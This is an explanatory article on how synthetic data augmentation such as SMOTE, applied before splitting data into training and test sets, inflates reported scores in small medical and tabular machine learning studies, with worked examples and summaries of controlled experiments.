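# Leakage through synthetic data augmentation in small-sample machine learning studies

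## Test sets, synthetic examples and the order of two steps

Leakage is an error in testing machine learning models in which information about the test examples reaches the model, or the choices behind it, before the test. Synthetic data augmentation, in which researchers enlarge a dataset with artificial examples computed from the real ones, is common when data are few and can cause leakage. If researchers augment the data before setting some aside for the test, artificial examples computed from the test examples end up in the training data. The test score then rises, although the model would do no better on new patients or recordings. The documented instances come mostly from fields where data are scarce, such as medicine, neuroscience and automatic emotion recognition.

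### Testing on held-out data

The models are mostly classifiers, which take measurements of a case, such as the features of a scan or a voice recording, and return a label such as "ill" or "healthy". A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of cases with known labels. Its score on those same cases is almost worthless as evidence of how it will perform on new ones. As Lones (2021) explains in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, a guide for research students, a complex enough model can learn its training set completely and pick up nothing that holds for other cases. Researchers therefore keep some labelled cases out of training and score the model on those. This test set can stand in for future patients only if it shares no cases with the training set and resembles the wider population.

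The simplest way to test a model is to split the data once. A team with 100 patients might train on 80 and test on 20. This leaves a fifth of the patients out of training and gives a noisy score. If 20 of the 100 patients are ill, the test set holds about four ill people, so one lucky prediction raises the share of ill people the model detects by 25 percentage points.

Most small studies use k-fold cross-validation instead. The team divides the data into k equal parts, or folds, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test set once. With 100 patients and five folds, this produces five models, each trained on 80 patients, and one prediction for each patient from a model trained without that patient. The team then pools the predictions or averages the five scores. Ten folds are more or less the standard, according to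 Lones, and many teams also stratify, keeping the share of ill and healthy cases the same in every fold.

In *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, Demircioğlu (2026) explains that studies in radiomics (prediction from numerical features of medical images) are often small because experts must label each image by hand, some diseases are rare, and privacy rules limit sharing. Data from a second hospital would make a better test, but they are often unavailable. The cross-validation score is then the only evidence that the model works, so no other test can reveal a mistake in the cross-validation.

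### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Take the rarer or more interesting class, such as the ill, as "positive". Four scores recur in this literature:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model labels correctly.
- Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model labels positive.
- Specificity is the share of negative cases that the model labels negative.
- AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

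Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a mammography dataset with 11,183 samples, of which 260 are calcifications, the finding of interest. A rule that labels every sample normal has 97.68% accuracy and 100% specificity, but zero sensitivity. A decision tree reached about 97% accuracy on the same data, according to the survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), so accuracy alone would rank it below that rule.

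AUC avoids this problem because it compares positives with negatives and does not depend on how many there are of each. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. Suppose a model gives two ill people the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill person scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy person, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The "always normal" rule gives everybody the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is 0.5. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people wrongly labelled positive as the cut-off for a positive label moves.

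Even without synthetic examples, small studies can be off by 0.1 in AUC, which is a large error. Demircioğlu split each of 32 radiomics datasets in half, used cross-validation on one half to choose among many model settings, and tested the chosen model on the other half. When the same folds were used both to pick the settings and to compute the score, the score exceeded the test result by 0.06 to 0.13 on average, depending on the variant, because the best of many settings looks good partly by luck on those folds. When the score came from a separate holdout set, the gap stayed below 0.01. The gap was also close to zero for ordinary cross-validation on 110 datasets with few features, so the problem mainly affects data with many features, few cases and a weak signal.

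### Why researchers make synthetic examples, and how

A synthetic example is a data point computed from real ones or produced with a generator, rather than observed. Researchers make them when they have too few cases overall, or when one class is much rarer than the other. Chawla and colleagues note that in fraud detection the common class often outnumbers the rare one by 100 to 1. A method that minimises total errors can then ignore the rare class and still make few errors, as the mammography rule does. Oversampling counters this by adding copies or synthetic examples of the rarer class until the classes are closer in size.

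The crudest way is to copy rare-class examples exactly. Chawla and colleagues found that decision trees respond badly to copies: the tree carves out a tiny region around each repeated point and learns little about the space between them. Their alternative, SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), places new points in that space. It takes a rare-class example x_i, finds its nearest neighbours within the rare class (five in the original version), picks one of them, x_j, and computes

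$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i),$$

with u drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The new point lies on the straight line between the two and gets the rare-class label. In the paper's own example x_i is (6, 4) and x_j is (4, 3). If u comes out as 0.5, the new point is (5, 3.5); if u is 0.1, it is (5.8, 3.9), which is nearly a copy of x_i. To triple the rare class, SMOTE makes two such points from every example, each towards a different neighbour.

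The parent examples of a synthetic example are the real data points it is made from. A copy has one parent and a SMOTE point has two. SMOTE takes little compute and works with any classifier. Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works citing the original SMOTE paper by November 2026, half of them from fields outside computer science.

Researchers usually augment images and sounds by altering the raw recording. *Automated FDG uptake/PET-CT fused scan diagnosis of various lymph node tumors*, which detects tumours in scans, used horizontal and vertical flips, 45-degree rotations, and brightness changes of up to 40% in either direction. For audio, researchers add noise or shift the pitch. Each altered version comes from one original and keeps that original's label, on the assumption that, for example, flipping a scan doesn't change whether it shows a tumour. Chawla and colleagues took the idea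 for SMOTE from work on handwriting recognition that rotated and skewed the characters.

Finally, a team can train a generator on its data and use it to produce new examples. The best-known type is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces examples, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Diffusion models and language models can also generate new rows for a table. Intharah and colleagues found 561 publications proposing such methods for imbalanced data, 418 of them since 2023. Every example in the generator's training data has some influence on each synthetic example, so for the purpose of leakage all of them count as its parents.

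### The two orders

Pre-split augmentation runs like this:

1. Make synthetic examples from the data.
2. Divide the data into a training set and a test set.
3. Train the model on the training set and score it on the test set.

Training-only augmentation swaps the first two steps:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a test set.
2. Make synthetic examples from the training set.
3. Train the model on the enlarged training set and score it on the test set.

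Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, illustrate the difference between balancing the classes before and after the split with a toy dataset of 100 points, 20 of them positive. The following counts are calculated from those numbers. Balancing before the split adds 60 synthetic positives, for a total of 160 points. A random fifth of these, 32 points, becomes the test set. On average, the test set contains 16 positives, 12 of them synthetic, and the training set contains the other 48 synthetic points. If SMOTE made them, about 17 of the 48 were generated from at least one real point in the test set.

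If the data are split before augmentation, the test set has 20 points, all real, with about four positives. The training set has 16 positives and 64 negatives, and balancing it takes 48 synthetic points. It contains as many synthetic positives as before, but none of them has a parent in the test set.

Oversampling before splitting the data causes two problems. The test set no longer has real-world class proportions, and the training data contain information about test examples. *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, in the documentation of imbalanced-learn, a popular Python package for oversampling, distinguishes the two. Removing the synthetic points from the test set would fix only the first. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, shows the second on a small artificial dataset. The training data contained no test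 points in either condition, but when SMOTE was applied to the whole dataset before splitting, some synthetic training points lay very close to test points. With everything else fixed, the AUC was 0.71 in the correct order and 0.87 in the wrong one. The inflation, defined as a method's score under a leaky procedure minus its score under a clean one, was therefore 0.16.

In cross-validation, the correct order has to hold within every fold. A team with five folds makes synthetic examples five times, each time from the four folds used for training. If the team uses a GAN, it has to train the GAN five times too. This takes a lot of computation, so the team may be tempted to train it once on all the data. Chawla and colleagues seem to have followed the correct order in 2002. In their ten-fold cross-validation on the mammography data, they describe oversampling from a training set with about 233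 of the 260 rare cases.

Augmenting only the training data is legitimate, and Lones recommends it for small datasets. Intharah and colleagues cite a benchmark on 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the mean AUC of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, from 0.857 to 0.900. In their own tests with two stronger methods, random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE made no reliable difference to AUC. Gains in AUC without leakage therefore tend to be modest. If oversampling raises a paper's AUC from mediocre to near-perfect, it is worth checking whether the researchers oversampled before splitting the data.

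### The same person on both sides

The same studies often have a different error, repeated-measurement leakage, which can occur without synthetic examples. Many datasets contain several real recordings of each person, or segments cut from one long recording. If some of a person's recordings or segments are used for training and others for testing, the model can score well by recognising the person.

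Saeb and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the problem with four imaginary people and a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide here, so a model tested on a person it has never seen is right about half the time. If each person has ten recordings and these are split at random between training and test sets, accuracy rises to 100%, because the model has already seen, for example, that the person who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy.

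The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all examples from one source on the same side of the split. Health researchers call this subject-wise splitting, as opposed to record-wise splitting. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a tutorial, uses these terms.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) put the two errors in different classes in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a survey that counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields (294 in the version published a year later). Oversampling before the split is a failure to separate training data from test data. Having the same people in both sets is a mismatch between the test and the claim, because the claim is about new patients but the model was tested on patients whose data it had already seen. If a device is meant to work only for owners whose data it was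 trained on, testing it on fresh recordings of those owners is fair. Augmentation before the split can't be justified this way, because no future case will have been used to generate synthetic training examples. Vandewiele and colleagues also list the two as separate flaws in their review of studies that predict preterm birth.

Correcting one error does not correct the other. Splitting by recording and then augmenting only the training data still leaves the same people on both sides. Running SMOTE before splitting by person is also a problem, because a synthetic point may lie between the recordings of two people and so belong to neither. *Risk of data leakage in estimating the diagnostic performance*, a study of automated psychiatric diagnosis, deliberately combined both errors in one condition by augmenting each participant's trials and then randomly assigning them to training and test data.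 Splitting by person first and augmenting second avoids both errors. *Calibrated Transformer Fusion for Dual-View Low-Energy CESM Classification*, a breast-imaging study, did this, with five folds grouped by patient and random flips and small rotations applied only to the training data.

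## Why the wrong order raises the score

Pre-split augmentation can raise a test score by five routes:

- A synthetic training point has a parent in the test set.
- A synthetic test point has a parent in the training set.
- Two synthetic points, one in training and one in the test set, share a parent.
- The test set holds so many synthetic points that a model can find the rare class just by detecting them.
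- A generator learns from all the data, test examples included, and passes on some of what it learned to the training set.

An example with 262 negative and 38 positive cases shows how strong these routes can be. These are the class sizes of a preterm-birth dataset that Vandewiele and colleagues studied. To balance the classes, SMOTE has to add 224 synthetic positives, which make up 85% of the enlarged positive class. A random 80/20 split of the resulting 524 points puts about 105 in the test set: 52 negatives, 45 synthetic positives and seven or eight real positives. The probabilities and distances below follow from these counts and the SMOTE formula.

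### What class balance changes by itself

The altered class proportions of the test set change some scores without any leakage. A rule that labels everything negative has 87% accuracy on the original 300 cases and 50% on the balanced data. Precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, moves the other way. Intharah and colleagues write it in terms of the share of positives, π:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

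A model with 60% sensitivity and 70% specificity has a precision of 22% on the original data and 67% after balancing, although it classifies each case as before. Its accuracy falls slightly, from 69% to 65%. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same because none of them depends on the share of positives.

Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, isolated the effect of class balance with random undersampling, which balances the classes by discarding cases from the larger one. They simulated 1,000 cases, a tenth of them positive, with features unrelated to the labels. Discarding negatives before cross-validation left the AUC at 0.50, the level expected by chance, but raised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, from 0.17 to 0.50. Class balance alone can therefore raise F1 or precision, but it doesn't explain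 a rise in AUC.

### Training points made from test examples

Each of the 224 synthetic positives has two parents, so a real positive has about 11.8 synthetic children on average. If the split puts that case in the test set, about 9.4 of its children go to the training set. Some cases have fewer children because they are rarely among another case's nearest neighbours. But SMOTE starts from each case about six times on average, so the chance that a test positive has no child in training is below 1%.

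The synthetic cases made from a test case lie on lines between it and its neighbours, at distances spread evenly from zero to the full gap. If the gaps are similar in length, the closest of nine synthetic cases is on average about a tenth of the gap from the test case.

The wrong order directly raises the score of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the closest training point. Suppose the features carry no information about the label. The closest real case to a positive is then another positive only about one time in eight, and on average about 20 negatives lie closer to it than the neighbour SMOTE picks. But if a synthetic child lies a tenth of the way to that neighbour, then with three features the sphere around the positive that reaches the child has a thousandth of the volume of the one that reaches the neighbour, so it will seldom contain any of those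 20 negatives. The closest training point is then usually the child, and the classifier correctly labels the case positive without having learned anything that would help with a new patient.

With plain copies, the distance between a copy and its original is zero. If each positive appears r times in the data and a fraction p of the data goes to the test set, the probability that a test copy has an identical copy in the training set is about 1 − p^(r−1). With seven copies and a fifth of the data held out, this is 99.99%. Blagus and Lusa derive the exact probability, which also rises with class imbalance and with smaller test sets.

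SMOTE points can even reveal where a held-out case lies. In *SMOTE and Mirrors*, a privacy study, Ganev, Nazari and colleagues (2025) reconstructed real cases from synthetic ones alone. Three or more synthetic points made from the same pair of real cases fall on one line, and a real case lies where at least three such lines meet. Across eight datasets, every case they reconstructed was real. They recovered 43% of the rare class in the dataset where the common class was 8.6 times as large, and all of it in the datasets where the common class was at least 26 times as large. An ordinary classifier doesn't search for intersecting lines, so it may use far less information than these results show is available.

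### Test points made from training examples

Sensitivity in the worked example depends mostly on the 45 synthetic positives in the test set. Each of these points has two parents, and each parent is in the training set with probability 0.8, so the probability that at least one parent is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 0.96.

A SMOTE point lies at the random fraction u of the gap from one parent, and so at 1 − u from the other. Its average distance from the nearer parent, as a share of the gap, is

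$$E[\min(u, 1-u)] = 2\int_0^{1/2} u\,du = \frac{1}{4}.$$

For the parents (6, 4) and (4, 3) used earlier to illustrate SMOTE, the gap is 2.24 and a quarter of it is 0.56. The nearer parent is sometimes in the test set too, so the closest parent in training is on average a third of the gap away. That is still much closer than real positives usually are to each other. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, this parent will often rank closer than any negative.

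### Synthetic points with a shared parent

About 4% of the synthetic test points have both parents in the test set. These points still have siblings in the training set, as does nearly every other synthetic test point. On average, a synthetic test point has around 17 siblings in the training set.

Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, point out that SMOTE points correlate with their parents and with other synthetic points that share those parents. They find that when data have many features, a case and its chosen neighbour behave almost like independent draws. Under that assumption, the SMOTE formula gives a correlation of 0.61 between a synthetic point and a parent, 0.38 between synthetic points that share one parent, and 0.75 between those that share both. Two unrelated real cases would have a correlation of zero. With few features, neighbours already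 resemble each other, so all these values are higher.

Augmented images and recordings also leak information when versions of the same original fall on both sides of the split. For example, the flipped version of a scan may land in the test set and the brightened version in the training set. A grouped split can prevent this by keeping all versions of a scan together. It is much less useful after SMOTE, because each synthetic point links two real cases and other synthetic points link those to further cases, until most of the rare class is one group.

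### A test set full of synthetic points

All the negatives in the worked example are real, and 85% of the positives are synthetic. A model that detected synthetic points perfectly, but could not otherwise separate the classes, would have an AUC of 0.93 and 93% accuracy. It would be useless in a clinic, where all the data come from real patients.

SMOTE points can be detectable because they vary less than real ones. If the parents are independent and have variance σ², a synthetic point has variance

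$$E[(1-u)^2 + u^2]\,\sigma^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\sigma^2,$$

a result that Blagus and Lusa also derive. Across many features the difference adds up. With 100 independent features of variance 1, the squared distance from the class average is about 100 for a real case, give or take 14, and about 67 for a typical synthetic one.

This shrinkage can also make the nearest-neighbour argument fail. Points near the centre are relatively close to all other points, so in data with many features, test cases of both classes tend to be closest to a synthetic positive. In one of Blagus and Lusa's simulations with 80 training cases, this was true of every test case once there were 300 features. The classifier then labels everything positive, and specificity falls to zero. Leakage may therefore show up less when a team uses nearest neighbours on raw high-dimensional data than when it uses another classifier or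 first selects a few features.

In *SMOTE: Are We Learning to Classify or to Detect Synthetic Data?*, Boudegzdame, Sedki and colleagues (2024) suspected that their model had learned to detect synthetic points. The model predicted haemorrhage from hospital prescriptions, and 3.47% of the patients were positive. After oversampling, it did well on training data and on oversampled validation data but poorly on the original data. They then trained a neural network to tell real positives from SMOTE-generated ones, and it reached an AUC of 0.97. One clue was that real positives had about 35 drug codes on average and synthetic ones about 20, possibly because codes present in only one parent tended to drop out.

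This experiment shows that the cue was present and easy to learn. It doesn't prove that the original model relied on it, since ordinary overfitting could also explain good scores on synthetic data and poor ones on real data. The cue may also be weaker elsewhere. When Ganev and colleagues trained random forests to distinguish real records from synthetic ones on eight datasets, precision and recall (sensitivity) were close to zero. These scores are only weak evidence of a weak cue, because real records were heavily outnumbered and a forest that labels nearly everything synthetic would score the same. An AUC would have been more informative.

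A classifier can learn to detect synthetic points even when the training and test sets share no parents. If a team splits the data first and then oversamples the two sets separately, no test point has a parent or sibling in the training set, but the test set still contains many synthetic positives.

### Generators trained on all the data

If a team trains a GAN or diffusion model before splitting the data, every test example contributes to every synthetic point. The amount of leakage depends on what the generator retains from its training data. If it learned only the average and spread of the 38 positives, any one case would shift the average by roughly 1/38 of its distance from the average of the others, so the leakage would be slight. If it memorised the 38 cases, it would produce near-copies of them, and the leakage would be as bad as with plain duplication.

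Small datasets make memorisation more likely. Even a normal distribution over ten features has 65 parameters to estimate (ten means, ten variances and 45 covariances), which is more than the number of positives. Neural generators usually have thousands of adjustable weights, but early stopping or added noise can limit how closely they follow individual cases.

There is less direct evidence on learned generators than on SMOTE. Ganev and colleagues cite work by Sidorenko and Tiwald in which some diffusion models for tabular data generated points closer to their training records than SMOTE did. This suggests memorisation, but average distance to the training records is a poor measure of it. Ganev and colleagues show that this measure misses most of the leakage from SMOTE.

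They also used a better test, a membership inference attack. For each of up to 100 real cases per dataset, they ran SMOTE hundreds of times, sometimes with the case in the data and sometimes without. They then trained a classifier to tell from summary statistics of the synthetic data, such as averages and correlations, whether the case had been included. Its AUC averaged 0.93, and was also 0.93 on a dataset with only about 35 rare cases. Running the same comparison on a GAN would show how much a single test patient affects its output. Intharah and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers have to measure exposure of training records separately for each generator. A result for one diffusion model on a large table is weak evidence about a GAN trained on 38 patients.

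### When the inflation should be large

Stronger imbalance should make it worse, because balancing then takes more synthetic points. With r negatives for every positive, SMOTE gives each real positive an average of 2(r − 1) children. In an 80/20 split this works out as follows:

| Negatives per positive | Synthetic share of positives | Training children per real test positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 0.3 |
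| 2 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 6.9 (worked example) | 85% | 9.4 |
| 20 | 95% | 30 |

The inflation depends more on the number of synthetic points than on class imbalance itself. Demircioğlu tested two variants of SMOTE that generate points even when the data are balanced, and they inflated scores on balanced datasets too.

A more flexible model should also gain more from the leakage. The synthetic cases generated from a test case form a small cluster of positives around it. A deep decision tree can draw a boundary around that cluster, and a nearest-neighbour classifier does so automatically. A logistic regression on three features fits a single plane to all 419 training points, and nine extra points near one test case barely move it. The same regression on hundreds of features has far more freedom, so the gain should depend on the model's flexibility relative to the number of cases.

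The effect of sample size is less straightforward. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, prove that default SMOTE comes closer to copying real cases as the rare class grows. A synthetic point typically lies at a distance of order (k/n)^(1/d) from the case it started from, for k neighbours, n rare cases and d features. In their experiments with random forests of fixed depth, SMOTE behaved like plain duplication. This might suggest that leakage gets worse with more data.

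As a dataset grows, synthetic points fall closer to their parents, but real neighbours also get closer to each other. The average distance from a synthetic point to its nearer parent stays at a quarter of the distance between its two parents, so a nearest-neighbour classifier should gain about as much from leakage with 3,800 positives as with 38, provided the imbalance is the same. For a model of fixed flexibility, the gain should shrink as the sample grows, because each case and the synthetic points made from it have less weight in the fit. Demircioğlu's simulation fits this reasoning, since it used a deliberately flexible classifier and the inflation hardly depended on sample size.

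Inflation is also likely to be larger in small studies because models trained on few cases usually score lower without leakage, which leaves more room for leakage to raise the score. On an easy task where the AUC without leakage is already 0.98, leakage can add at most 0.02.

### Why discarding cases leaks little

Random undersampling creates no new points, so each remaining case is in either the training set or the test set, and no training point derives from a test case. Undersampling before the split changes little except the class balance of the test set.

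This doesn't hold for every method of discarding cases. Before cross-validation, Rahman and Davis grouped the common class into three clusters and balanced the data by sampling from one cluster at a time. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than with random undersampling. Blagus and Lusa consider the result invalid because cases from the same cluster resemble each other and are easier to classify, in the test set as well as in training. They raise the same concern about NearMiss, which chooses common-class cases by their distance from rare-class ones. If a team runs it on the whole dataset, cases that later end up in the test set affect which cases are kept.

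### Why cross-validation repeats the error

Cross-validation protects against an unlucky split, but it doesn't fix a problem that arises before the data are split. With five folds, the figures from the worked example apply to every fold, so averaging the five scores reduces the noise but not the inflation. The folds may also agree closely, which makes the result look more reliable than it is. Repeating the procedure with new random folds doesn't help, since the same 224 synthetic points are in the data each time.

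Using more folds makes the leakage slightly worse. With ten folds, a synthetic test point has a parent in the training set with probability 0.99, and a real test positive has about 10.6 children in the training set. Blagus and Lusa found in their simulations that inflation increased slightly with more folds.

The error can also lead a team to choose the wrong method, because leakage raises some methods' cross-validation scores more than others'. On a hepatitis dataset, Blagus and Lusa found that oversampling before cross-validation made oversampling look like the best way to handle the class imbalance. With the steps in the right order, oversampling was the worst of the methods they compared, and discarding negatives worked much better.

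## Controlled experiments on how large the inflation is

Since 2015, several researchers have run the same methods on the same data with augmentation before and after the data split. The inflation they measured in AUC ranges from almost zero to nearly 0.5, the maximum possible when the clean score is 0.5. Its size depends mainly on how many synthetic points are added, how flexible the model is relative to the number of cases, and how well the model performs without leakage.

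### Random labels

If the labels are random, no model can beat an AUC of 0.5 on new cases, so any higher score must come from the procedure. Vandewiele and colleagues, who also re-ran eleven published preterm-birth studies, drew 10,000 points with five features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and labelled a random 10% positive. The AUC on the test set was 0.49 without SMOTE, 0.48 when they applied SMOTE only to the training data, and 0.95 when they applied it before the split.

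A dataset of 10,000 cases isn't small, but balancing this one still takes about eight synthetic positives for each real one.

In the 2024 radiomics study, Demircioğlu ran a similar simulation with two features and a support vector machine. The settings made this classifier extremely flexible, with the influence of a training point falling by half within a distance of about 0.04 on a square two units wide. The AUC stayed near 0.5 when SMOTE was applied only to the training data, but reached 0.90 when it was applied before the split. The inflation grew by roughly 0.10 each time the ratio of negatives to positives rose by one, until the AUC neared its ceiling, and it hardly depended on the number of cases.

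Blagus and Lusa had varied the number of synthetic points in their 2015 simulations. They used ten unrelated features, 10% positives, decision trees and two-fold cross-validation. Their version of SMOTE made one, two or five new points per positive and kept only as many negatives as it had made new points. For plain copying, they drew positives at random, with repeats, until there were as many as negatives. In the right order, every method had an AUC of 0.50. The wrong order produced this inflation:

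| Method | New positives per real one | Inflation, 100 cases | Inflation, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| SMOTE | 2 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| SMOTE | 5 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Copying | about 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Copying produced the largest inflation, but it also added the most points, so the table doesn't show that a copy leaks more than a SMOTE point. The inflation shrinks as the sample grows, unlike in Demircioğlu's simulation.

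### Radiomics and gene expression

The main part of Demircioğlu's 2024 study used 15 public radiomics datasets, each with 51 to 922 cases and 118 to 7,106 features. The larger class was at most four times the size of the smaller one. The study covered four oversampling methods, two methods that discard cases and one that does both. For each method, Demircioğlu ran five-fold cross-validation 30 times with the resampling inside the folds and 30 times with the resampling done before the data were split. In both versions, Demircioğlu tried many combinations of feature selection, classifier and settings and kept the best AUC. The inflation is the difference between the two best AUCs, averaged over the 30 runs.

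It reached 0.343 for the methods that add points and 0.042 for the two that only discard cases. Sensitivity rose by up to 0.33, specificity by up to 0.37 and balanced accuracy, the average of the two, by up to 0.31. (The abstract swaps the figures for specificity and balanced accuracy, which can't be right, because an average can't gain more than both of its parts.) The predicted probabilities also looked better, as the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, fell by up to 0.18.

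These are the largest values among the 15 datasets. For most methods, the inflation was small on nearly balanced data and grew with the imbalance. Demircioğlu suggests a rule of thumb of 0.10 in AUC per unit of imbalance. This rule should only apply to methods that stop adding points once the classes are equal.

One of Blagus and Lusa's real datasets has gene-expression measurements from 286 breast cancer patients, 107 of whom relapsed. There are only 1.7 patients without a relapse for each one with a relapse, so the rule predicts an inflation of about 0.07. Blagus and Lusa still made five synthetic points per relapse, and the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.91. The increase could be this large because the clean score was low enough to leave plenty of room for it, and because with 1,000 genes a tree can separate almost any group of patients from the rest.

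The study covered 16 real prediction tasks, six of them on gene expression. Discarding cases at random gave the same AUC whether it was done before or after splitting the data. On a lung dataset with 32 cases, the inflation was 0.14 with copying and 0.23 with five SMOTE points per positive, whereas copying had the larger inflation in the simulation. The lung data are less imbalanced than the simulated data, with nine positives and 23 negatives, so copying added only about 14 positives while SMOTE added 45. In both the simulation and the lung dataset, the method that added more points had the larger inflation.

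### Two thousand tabular datasets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with 29 experiments on 2,047 public two-class datasets. The median dataset had 1,901 rows and 18 features. Most of the experiments compared a clean five-fold cross-validation with one that used the same folds but contained a single deliberate error.

On 777 imbalanced datasets, Roth found practically the same inflation for SMOTE as for plain copying. The average inflation divided by its standard deviation across datasets, a measure of how consistent the effect is, was 0.55 for SMOTE and 0.56 for copying. These data do not support the idea that SMOTE is safer because its points are new.

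Roth describes the oversampling experiments in two incompatible ways. He writes in the introduction that the synthetic points came from training cases and stayed in the training set, but in the results section that the oversampling came before the split. If the introduction is right, the difference in scores is a real benefit of oversampling rather than leakage.

Roth's experiments probably measured oversampling done before the split. In small samples, Roth reports AUC differences of more than 0.2, while Vandewiele and colleagues gained roughly 0.03 to 0.10 from training-only oversampling on preterm-birth data. Roth also attributes the result to "leaked rows". However, the text of Roth's paper doesn't confirm when the oversampling was done, and the raw results were not public when it came out.

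A separate experiment on duplicates has no such ambiguity. Roth copied some of the test rows into the training data and compared six kinds of model. The table gives the same measure of consistency as above:

| Model | 5% duplicated | 10% duplicated | 30% duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
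| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class and can hardly adapt to a single row, whereas an unrestricted decision tree can fit every row exactly. XGBoost ranks lower than one might expect for such a strong method, probably because its default settings limit tree depth and penalise extreme predictions. The differences in AUC are modest. Inflation for decision trees exceeded that for logistic regression by 0.011 at 5% duplication and 0.064 at 30%.

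Some steps that use the test data before the split do no harm. Many researchers rescale their features with averages and spreads from the whole dataset, which textbooks warn against. When Roth did this on purpose, the average AUC stayed the same to three decimal places for both logistic regression and random forests. One test case barely moves an average over a thousand cases, whereas a synthetic point can lie very close to the test case it came from.

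### The effect of sample size

Roth also took datasets with at least 2,000 rows and drew smaller samples from them, keeping the class proportions fixed. Of these datasets, 206 were imbalanced enough for oversampling. The average inflation was:

| Rows | Oversampling | Scaling on all data |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.247 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.212 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.177 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.109 | 0.000 |
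| 1,000 | 0.079 | 0.001 |
| 2,000 | 0.069 | 0.001 |

The inflation from oversampling falls by more than two thirds as the dataset grows from 50 to 2,000 rows, but in Demircioğlu's simulation the number of cases hardly affected it.

The size of the inflation depends partly on the clean score, which is the score without leakage. This score stays at 0.5 with random labels, but on real data it usually rises with sample size, which leaves less room for inflation.

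The other factor is the model's flexibility. Demircioğlu's classifier could isolate a single point in a dataset of any size. Logistic regression, one of Roth's two main models, can fit 50 rows with 18 features almost perfectly, but it can't do this with 2,000 rows. Across datasets, the inflation from oversampling had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the number of features per case and −0.37 with the number of cases.

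Blagus and Lusa's simulation rules out the first explanation for its own results, because the labels were random and the clean AUC was therefore always 0.5. The inflation from copying still fell from 0.40 with 100 cases to 0.30 with 1,000. With 1,000 cases, about 99% of the copies in the test set had an identical copy in the training set. A tree grown until it fitted every training point would have labelled nearly all of these test copies positive. The actual trees got 84% of them right, so they must have stopped growing earlier, and a tree of limited size can isolate only a limited number of points.

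Roth, by contrast, concludes from a regression over seven of the experiments that dataset size explains almost nothing once the type of leakage is known. This is too strong for oversampling, because the regression fits one slope for sample size to all seven experiments, and only one of them is about oversampling. The table above is much better evidence on this question because it shows the same datasets at decreasing sizes.

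More data tends to reduce the inflation, but no sample size is safe. Blagus and Lusa found only a marginal effect on datasets of 4,177 and 17,307 cases, while others have found large effects on datasets of similar size or larger.

### Card fraud and customer churn

In *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance*, Kabane (2024) used 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. Kabane compared XGBoost's performance without resampling, after resampling only the training set, and after resampling before the split, using methods that included copying, random discarding, SMOTE and a GAN. Resampling before the split produced clearly higher scores than resampling only the training set, and Kabane attributes the difference to leakage.

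The classes are so imbalanced that applying SMOTE before splitting the data makes the test almost meaningless. Balancing them would require about 580 synthetic frauds for every real one, so real cases would make up less than 0.2% of the frauds in the test set.

In customer churn, where the task is to predict which customers will leave, Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tried to separate the timing of the imbalance correction from its type. The data describe 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company, 1,869 of whom left. Roy trained ten classifiers on 15 random splits, with either SMOTE or class weighting, which makes errors on the rarer class cost more during training and creates no new examples. The mean F1 scores were:

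| Correction | Wrong order | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.839 | 0.579 |
| Class weighting | 0.572 | 0.570 |

The paper's headline figure is an F1 inflation of 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over SMOTE and class weighting. For SMOTE alone, the inflation is 26 points.

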